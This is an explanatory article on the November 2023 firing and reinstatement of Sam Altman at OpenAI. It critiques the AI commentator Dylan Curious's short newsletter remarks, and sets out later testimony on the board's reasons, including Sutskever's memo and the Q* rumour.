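# Dylan Curious on Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI

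## The five days at OpenAI, and who Dylan Curious is

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, without public warning. Late the following Tuesday, after almost all the staff had threatened to leave, the company announced that he would return. The crisis startled the technology industry and drew attention to its disagreement over how to build AI safely.

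Dylan Jorgensen publishes videos, a newsletter and podcasts about AI under the name Dylan Curious. Around March 2024, he discussed Altman's return and the new directors who had just joined OpenAI's board in a newsletter post. His remarks are brief, and much of the evidence on why the directors fired Altman came out later. To judge his remarks, readers need to know what happened in those five days and something about how he gathers his news.

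### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and several others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a company under the nonprofit and let investors buy into it. In its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $1 million stake could pay out up to $100 million. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

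The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The company's first legal duty was to OpenAI's charter, which aims for artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) to benefit all of humanity. Investors and employees signed papers that had a big purple box at the start, accepting that this duty came before their own returns. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

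Microsoft, the largest backer, had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. It held a minority stake in a second company, OpenAI LLC, and the capped-profit company held the majority, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia University law blog.

OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", but she thought investors would still have influence because they supplied the capital. Microsoft also supplied the computing power, which it could in principle withhold. The directors could therefore dismiss a chief executive without asking anyone, but they had very little protection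 from how investors and staff might respond.

Until that Friday the board had six members, Newsday reported. Three of them worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the outside directors held shares. They made up half the board, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman by simple majority. Sutskever sided with them, and "the old board" refers to these four.

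OpenAI has since restructured, but the nonprofit still controls the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the October 2025 arrangement, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation and can replace them at any time. The new structure no longer caps returns. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%.

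### From Friday to Tuesday

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman, asking to talk at noon the next day. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a post in which Brockman described what followed. Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. Brockman, the chairman, had not known about the meeting.

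In *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) reported that the board had carried out "a deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board said this had hindered its work and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no example of anything he had withheld or misstated. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive that day. Brockman was removed as chair and lost his board seat, though the directors expected him to stay on as an employee.

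Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours of Altman's firing. So did three senior researchers and dozens of other staff, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a chronology from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's managers had learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was told about a minute before the announcement, and the other investors had no advance notice. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then wrote to staff that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and that the board had not acted over malfeasance, finances or safety. Employees had a serious accusation and no facts to test it against, and the board's reasons remained unclear for a long time.

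Altman and the directors negotiated over the weekend, and Murati tried to bring him and Brockman back in different roles. The talks failed on Sunday 19 November, and Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return as chief executive. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

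By Monday morning Nadella had announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that the two men were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed Altman stepped down, although Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, treated the move to Microsoft as done and called the company the power player in the affair. Microsoft's offer was useful to Altman whether or not he took it up, because it gave OpenAI's employees somewhere else to work.

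In an open letter that began circulating on Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They called for the whole board's resignation, the reinstatement of Altman and Brockman, and new independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, which, they wrote, had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee. Microsoft had not publicly confirmed that assurance when the letter appeared.

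Reports from that Monday disagree on the number of signatures because it rose through the day. InformationWeek reported more than 500 and Maginative 737. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee, according to its story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Even if the count was well off, most of the staff were prepared to leave. The signers also alleged that when senior managers urged the directors to resign, the directors replied that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

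The signers included Murati, whom the board had promoted on Friday, and Sutskever, who wrote on X that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" and would do what he could to reunite the company. After he changed sides, the other three directors held out through Monday.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Taylor would chair the board, D'Angelo would stay on it, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, 2023).

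*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff that day, which give the rest of the terms. They wrote that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Brockman would again run the company alongside Altman. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, so D'Angelo was the only one of the six members who remained. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and was discussing how Sutskever could continue working at OpenAI. He also told staff that the company had not lost any employees, and named three researchers who had rejoined.

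Altman accepted one condition that could have gone against him, an independent review of the events overseen by the new board. On 8 December, Taylor announced that he and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The review ended in March 2024, the same month OpenAI added three directors.

### Dylan Curious

Jorgensen picked up this later news. He makes videos for a living. In CES's *Dylan Jorgensen*, a speaker profile for the consumer-electronics fair in Las Vegas, he introduces himself as "an AI enthusiast and self-proclaimed professional futurist" and a "friendly neighborhood AI guide" who clears away jargon. His session at the fair was about using AI tools to edit video, make graphics and reduce work.

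Dylan Curious came to AI news after the crisis. In his March 2024 post, *Will AI News Save My YouTube Channel?*, he told subscribers that despite his enthusiasm about AI, there was a whole field of AI news and research that he "had yet to explore". Other video makers had inspired him to try a news format, and he hoped it would revive the channel. Altman had been back at work for more than three months by then, so Dylan Curious was looking back on a crisis that had ended, in one of his first attempts at the format.

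Dylan Curious still publishes his newsletter alongside the YouTube channel. It covers a wide range of topics, and the home page of the *Dylan Curious Newsletter* lists one issue on "AI funerals, super-Earths, and smarter robots". Since 2025 he has also made two podcasts. One is an interview show with Wes Roth, *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious*, which lists 27 episodes. He told subscribers in *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast* that the show's guests in June and July 2025 included David Shapiro on an economy without jobs and Mike Israetel on why a superintelligence would outthink humanity.

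The other podcast is a solo show named after him, with the motto "Just a guy trying to understand AI one podcast at a time". MyPodcastData's *Dylan Curious*, a directory entry with chart positions up to June 2026, lists 143 episodes, released about once every three days. That pace leaves little time for any single story, as the episode notes show.

Dylan Curious's notes for an early February 2026 episode about Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, divide its 26 minutes into 14 chapters and list 12 links. One chapter, on the mistake of assuming that superintelligence is just around the corner, lasts a little over two minutes and matches a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The next spends under two minutes on a study of gut bacteria and the immune system, with a link to the science news site Phys.org. Robot joints, antidepressants and the nature of time get similar treatment. He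 sometimes spends longer on a subject. A few days earlier, he gave ten minutes to OpenClaw, an AI agent that works deep inside a user's own devices, and its privacy risks.

His sources vary widely in quality. His episode notes for January and February 2026 link to journal articles and Quanta Magazine, which reports carefully on mathematics and science, but also to opinion pieces on the blogging site Medium and a news item about aliens farming human misery. Three links in one episode's notes include a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, which suggests he found those pages through the chatbot.

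In a chapter title from the 28 January 2026 episode, Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory, "Proves that AI Doesn't Need Human Data". The matching link leads to a Medium article with nearly the same claim in its headline, and the list of links includes no paper by the laboratory. Jorgensen may well have qualified the claim on air. Still, the notes show that he mostly reads and explains what others have published, so his coverage of a story like the crisis can be only as good as the reports he starts from.

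OpenAI comes up often in the solo show. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dylan Curious* lists episodes titled "OpenAI Countersued Elon Musk" (April 2025) and "I Read the Microsoft-OpenAI Contract. It's Chilling." (July 2025). The notes for a May 2025 episode, "OpenAI - The Story They Tried to Bury", list AI avatars, dad jokes, robot gods and Amazon's dealings with unions, but not Altman's dismissal.

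## What Dylan Curious said about Altman's return and the new board

Dylan Curious's known comments on the crisis are five sentences in the March 2024 post. He told subscribers that OpenAI had reinstated Altman, that the details of the falling-out were still confidential, and that three new directors would bring a broader approach to running the company.

No video that Dylan Curious made about the crisis in November or December 2023 has turned up, which fits his late start in AI news. The title of his post ends with "Please Watch", which suggests that the post accompanied a video, and he may have said more there. In the post, OpenAI's leadership was one item in a round-up that also covered image generation, Anthropic's Claude 3 model, military drones and the design of biological molecules.

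His 2025 podcast episodes on OpenAI add little. The notes for "OpenAI - The Story They Tried to Bury" (29 May) do not mention the firing, and neither does MyPodcastData's description of "I Read the Microsoft-OpenAI Contract. It's Chilling." (4 July). That description mentions fake girlfriends, hidden apps and "Microsoft playing AGI hardball". The last item probably concerns a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's public statements.

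Two other episodes from that summer have Sutskever's name in the title or Musk's quarrel with Altman in the description, but their titles and descriptions don't mention the firing either. The descriptions are only a few lines long and the shows run half an hour, so Dylan Curious may have brought it up on air.

### A board seat, not a job

The post presents "the reinstatement of CEO Sam Altman" as that week's news, but Altman had returned as chief executive in November 2023. He regained his seat on the board on 8 March 2024, as OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*.

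Dylan Curious may have taken the word from a headline. TechCrunch's *OpenAI announces new board members, reinstates CEO Sam Altman* (2024) has nearly his wording and pairs the same two pieces of news, though the story itself is about the board seat. In *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI*, Deliso (2024) of ABC News correctly reported that Altman would remain CEO, but her article appeared with a video titled "Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO".

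The story was easy to get slightly wrong, and other reporters made mistakes about the board that day. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that Brockman would also rejoin the board, but he did not. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) put the number of directors at eight, but OpenAI named seven. Dylan Curious may instead have been using "reinstatement" loosely, since the directors who oversaw the outside review had just recommended that the full board endorse the November decision to rehire Altman.

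Still, the difference between the job and the board seat matters. In November Altman had agreed to return without his seat, one of the few concessions he made. A chief executive answers to the board, but one who is also a director votes on its decisions, including the choice of future directors. If a simple majority of the seven directors could dismiss him, removing him again would take four of the other six, and D'Angelo was the only one of those six who had voted to remove him the first time. Subscribers who relied on the post would have learned that Altman had his job back, which was old news, and missed that he had regained a vote on the board that supervises him.

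### What stayed confidential

Dylan Curious wrote that "the specifics behind the breach of trust with board members remain confidential". He was right on the main point. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that although WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, OpenAI published only a summary of their findings.

In that summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. Gerut pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal. In the newsletter The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, Ken Yeung asked whether anyone had resolved the underlying problems and found "little transparency" on that.

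The phrase "breach of trust" is Dylan Curious's own, or at least not OpenAI's. It implies that somebody, presumably Altman, violated that trust. OpenAI's new directors had good reason to prefer "breakdown," which leaves open who was to blame.

He also left out what the summary did disclose. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This was probably the most newsworthy finding for people who follow AI. Some people had speculated on social media that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous AI, and Semafor read Taylor's safety remarks as an attempt to end that theory.

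WilmerHale also criticized the directors for firing Altman quickly, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. The directors had expected the firing to ease problems in the company's management and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Taylor added on a call with reporters that they had acted in good faith.

WilmerHale concluded that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that "his conduct did not mandate removal", meaning that nothing he did obliged the directors to fire him. Semafor overstated this finding when it reported that the investigation had "found no wrongdoing", as did The Letter Two when it wrote that Altman "has been cleared of any wrongdoing". WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original statement, which charged that he had not been consistently candid, accurately gave the directors'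 reasons, but the summary does not address whether the charge was true. Dylan Curious wrote only that the specifics were confidential, and so avoided overstating the findings as more experienced writers did.

Some observers doubted the review itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, titled one section of his account "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". His main evidence was a Washington Post report in which a person interviewed by WilmerHale said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Employees with complaints about Altman, who had just won a fight for his job, would have had reason to keep quiet. Mowshowitz later softened the charge, calling the investigation "only mostly fake", because the lawyers might have found something too serious to ignore and Altman could not be sure they wouldn't.

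One anonymous interviewee is limited evidence, and OpenAI wrote that many employees and several former directors had cooperated. But Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The public has only their summary of the lawyers' findings, which is best read as a client's account of an investigation it commissioned.

Some specifics had already leaked by the time Dylan Curious wrote. According to Zvi, The New York Times reported shortly before OpenAI released the summary that Murati and Sutskever had both been major sources for the board's case against Altman. Zvi added that Murati strongly denied it. Within three months, Toner gave her reasons in a May 2024 interview, including the complaint that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

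Even so, much remained unclear. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him. The host of WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio programme that covered their investigation, still described the whole affair as "mired in secrecy and confusion".

### Three new directors

Dylan Curious described the new appointments as "a broader, multidisciplinary approach to steering the organization". He credited Sue Desmond-Hellmann with expertise in biotechnology and Nicole Seligman with "legal acumen in the entertainment industry", and thought Fidji Simo's arrival reflected the growing use of AI in commerce. His facts match the biographies OpenAI published on 8 March, but the interpretation seems to be his own. OpenAI stressed that the three had led global organizations and dealt with complicated regulation.

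OpenAI's biographies of the new directors make a better case for them than he did. Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who ran product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she helped lead work on the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She later headed the University of California, San Francisco, and then the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product, and many people who worry about AI would like its developers to face a similar requirement.

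Seligman's legal career extended well beyond entertainment law. She oversaw Sony's legal and compliance work around the world as its general counsel, and had represented President Clinton as a litigator. Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had previously run the Facebook app.

The old board had lacked this kind of experience in November. A seasoned general counsel would have known to document the case against Altman, hear his side and prepare Microsoft for the news. Even Zvi, who disliked the appointments, granted that the new directors had "the gravitas the old board lacked". He also noted that they had no known strong ties to Altman, and that Microsoft and the other investors had received no seats. Employees would find it harder to dismiss the new directors as incapable of overseeing the company.

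Mowshowitz complained that the new board's three members had the wrong expertise. As far as he could tell, none of them understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on its existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The old board had included Sutskever and Brockman, who could judge technical claims for themselves, and Toner, who studied AI policy. He thought nobody on the new board could check what Altman told them about the technology or its risks, though D'Angelo might come closest.

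Zvi wanted at least one more director with strong technical knowledge and one strong advocate on existential risk. In his view, a board exists to control the company, above all by deciding whether to fire the chief executive and who will sit on the board next. Prestige and connections are useful but can distract from that job.

Mowshowitz said he had done only "some quick investigation", which included asking several chatbots and his Twitter followers. He also conceded that people who had never spoken about existential risk might take it seriously once they looked into it. But OpenAI's biographies support part of his complaint, because none of them mentions any work on AI. The new board was "multidisciplinary" in that it brought in people from medicine, law and retail. Dylan Curious did not ask whether any of its members specialized in AI safety.

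He also did not mention the other changes that OpenAI announced that day. The board adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a committee on the company's mission and strategy, and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns.

For safety, the hotline may matter more than anyone's career history. Directors who meet occasionally depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them, and the old board's public complaint was that Altman had not been candid. An anonymous hotline lets staff report concerns without going through him. Its value depends on who reads the reports and what the directors have to do about them, which OpenAI did not explain.

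Simo has since gone from overseeing OpenAI to helping run it. By May 2026 she was its chief executive of AGI deployment, according to Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026), a review of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Dylan Curious's remark linking her to AI in commerce has therefore held up fairly well. Her new role does not help his case for the new board, though, because she was one of the three outsiders he praised and now works for the management she joined the board to oversee.

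### Whether better directors are enough

Two members of the old board soon argued in The Economist that governments should regulate AI companies. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that when they joined OpenAI, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021, they were "cautiously optimistic" that its way of governing itself could be a model for others. Their experience convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, a more varied board does not solve the problem, because a doctor, a lawyer and a retail executive would face the same pressure from investors and from employees with money at stake.

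Toner and McCauley are not neutral, since they lost their seats in the crisis and their argument makes that defeat look almost inevitable. But the argument fits what happened, because the directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman and still could not keep him from returning.

WilmerHale's findings fit another explanation equally well, that the directors handled the firing badly. If a better-prepared board could have held out, Dylan Curious's confidence in experienced directors would be broadly justified. But the staff and Microsoft may have been able to force Altman's return whatever the directors said. We can't tell which is true from one failed dismissal.

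Later events give more support to Toner and McCauley. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap it had set on investors' returns.

OpenAI could not complete the change entirely on its own terms. Nolan (2025) reported that the company had secured regulatory approval and had tried to meet some of the objections by promising large charitable grants, including $25 billion for work on health and on helping society cope with the disruption AI may cause. The grants could do a lot of good, but they don't give anyone outside the company more say over how OpenAI builds or releases its models.

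OpenAI and Microsoft removed another limit in April 2026, when they rewrote their agreement. Nusca (2026) reports in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury* that the new terms dropped the provision that would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft once it achieved AGI. Instead, Microsoft got a guaranteed 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. On the same day, Willison concluded that the older clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights at AGI appeared to be gone too. Dylan Curious had called the contract "chilling" in an episode title the summer before.

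Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had broken their commitment to keep it a nonprofit. According to Nusca, he asked for $150 billion in damages, OpenAI's full return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The judge split the trial into one part on liability and another on remedies, and a jury of nine was to give an advisory verdict on liability.

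Platformer's *Following* reported that Musk lost and vowed to appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had kept their commitments about its nonprofit status, so the result doesn't show how well the board supervises Altman. But if Musk had won, a judge could have considered removing Altman. For now, that decision belongs to OpenAI's directors, as it did in November 2023.

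## Why the board acted: Sutskever's memos and the Q* rumour

When Dylan Curious told subscribers in March 2024 that the details were confidential, two theories about the firing had been circulating for months. One was that Sutskever had led the removal because something in OpenAI's research frightened him. The other was that a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") had alarmed the board. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Murati have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. They described a more ordinary problem: people who worked closely with Altman had stopped believing him.

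### "What did Ilya see?"

People online began asking "What did Ilya see?" Sutskever was an obvious person to ask about because, as chief scientist, he would have known of a dangerous result before the outside directors did. He had also supplied the vote they needed and broken the news to Altman on the video call. In a book chapter, the technical publisher Manning calls the question "a symbol of the broader uncertainty surrounding frontier AI".

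Some reporting backed a milder version of the theory, which did not require a secret discovery. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported the idea that the firing grew out of deep disagreements over how fast to sell the technology and how much to spend on safety.

Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, quickly rejected the safety theory. He wrote on X on 20 November that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He presumably heard this from the directors who hired him. But he was also threatening to resign unless they showed him evidence against Altman, so he may have known little more than the public did.

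Toner later agreed with him. She told The Wall Street Journal that the decision came from a lack of trust and was not about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. At the trial in May 2026, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also said one starting point was Sutskever bringing her his concerns, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reported. The theory was therefore right that Sutskever played a leading part, but wrong about the motive.

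### What the directors complained about

Toner described some of the board's complaints in her May 2024 interview, and Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an account of the firing in March 2025. One complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million to invest in other companies. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share in its profits, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's account. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund. Even if that was true, the directors were responsible for policing conflicts of interest, and they could hardly do that without knowing what Altman owned.

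In Hagey's account, Murati told directors that she had doubts about Altman's leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. After the firing, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the management team would quit otherwise. Murati already knew much of the explanation because she had supplied a good deal of the evidence, but the other executives didn't, and the directors still refused to tell them.

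Lawyers later asked Sutskever about parts of Hagey's article. She had written that he was waiting until the make-up of the board would allow it to replace Altman. He confirmed this and explained that he had needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got when several directors left in quick succession. But he disputed her claim that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

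Sutskever also said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His doubts therefore began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nothing he may have seen in the laboratory in the autumn of 2023 started them.

### The 52-page memo

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025 in a deposition, a sworn interview before trial. He said he had sent a 52-page memo about Altman to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. The three had already discussed the problem with him, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought firing Altman was the right response.

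Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make them [the discussions] disappear". He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman, and his lawyers have a copy.

Several of his examples are complaints about management. In one, Altman told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, who now heads the rival laboratory Anthropic but then worked at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have turned them down outright.

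The memo's weakness is that it relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever testified that she had given him most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots. He also wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its president for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

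OpenAI's lawyer went through other people named in Sutskever's memo and asked him why he had not spoken to them. "It didn't occur to me," he answered. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand reports should be investigated further. He added that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. The outside review also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry.

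Even so, Sutskever did not take the accusations back. When the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He had reasons to go easy on OpenAI, since he still owned a stake in the company and believed that it was probably paying his legal fees. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that at the trial he put the stake at about $7 billion and repeated the charge of lying.

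Murati has now made some of the complaints herself. In recorded testimony at the trial, she said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This strengthens the memo, since its main source has repeated its central charge under oath, but it isn't independent confirmation because the memo was largely her account.

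Other evidence comes from people who did not depend on her. McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. In April 2026, after a year and a half of work, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker. They drew on memos by several people at OpenAI, including Amodei and Sutskever, and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported. Amodei left OpenAI about three years before the firing, so such complaints were not new in 2023. He also runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so his version warrants some caution.

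Altman denies the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, according to the Associated Press. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury reached its verdict against Musk within two hours. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

### How much safety had to do with it

Sutskever's memo also raised safety. One section concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, and the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

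At the trial, Murati described what appears to be the same episode. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. If she is right, the issue was more serious than office politics, because a safety review is of little use when the chief executive can get around it by misreporting what the lawyers think.

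McCauley made the connection more directly, saying there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board really oversaw the company, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", Piedmont Exedra reported. According to Reuters, Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour was not good for any ambitious aim, including safe AGI.

These statements fit Toner's denial that the firing was about safety. The directors thought they would one day have to make decisions about dangerous systems, and that they could not make them on the word of someone they didn't trust. They did not think OpenAI had already built something dangerous, and they were not trying to stop a particular product. According to Semafor, some directors took the memos as proof that Altman, whose job gave him responsibility for humanity's future, "could not be trusted". Such distrust is a reason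 to fire a chief executive before any emergency, but it is hard to explain to employees who have not seen the evidence.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

By Monday 20 November, Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and signed the employees' letter. Max Read, in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, attributed the apology to the tearful pleas of the wife of a colleague who had resigned. That may have been part of the reason, but Sutskever said in court that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

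He had badly misjudged the staff. Reuters reported that he spent most of the weekend off the internet and did not know at first that Microsoft was offering to take in Altman, Brockman and other employees. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

The directors were also considering a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the proposal came up that weekend, probably on the Saturday, and that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side approached the other first. He joined a call on which Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

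Sutskever and Toner also disagreed about whether OpenAI had to survive. In their letter, employees complained that executives had been told the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever recalled that Toner had said this. She has said that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, The Decoder reported. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

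That answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had seen something terrifying. Someone who believed OpenAI had built a threat to humanity would have had a strong reason to let it collapse, or at least to welcome a takeover by a company known for its caution. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to survive without Altman, and when that looked impossible, he chose to keep both. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. When he left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, he said it was because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

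### What Reuters reported about Q*

The Q* story appeared on 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI announced the deal for Altman's return. In Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two unnamed people said that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. One of the two sources said that some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Given vast computing power, it could solve certain mathematical problems at grade-school level, which made researchers very optimistic about what it would do later.

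Reuters acknowledged that its reporters had not seen the letter and that the researchers who wrote it did not respond. Nobody outside OpenAI could check what Q* could do. The sources also said the letter was one factor among several grievances, which included worries about selling new technology before understanding its consequences. Many people who repeated the story left out that the letter was only one factor.

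A remark by Altman made the timing of his firing look suspicious. The day before, he told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when researchers pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", the fourth time this had happened in OpenAI's history.

The dispute over the report began at once. One source told Reuters that OpenAI had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in an internal message to staff. A spokesperson replied that Murati's message had only alerted employees to certain news stories, without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that the story had been "refuted". That overstates the evidence, which was one anonymous person's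 word against that of two others.

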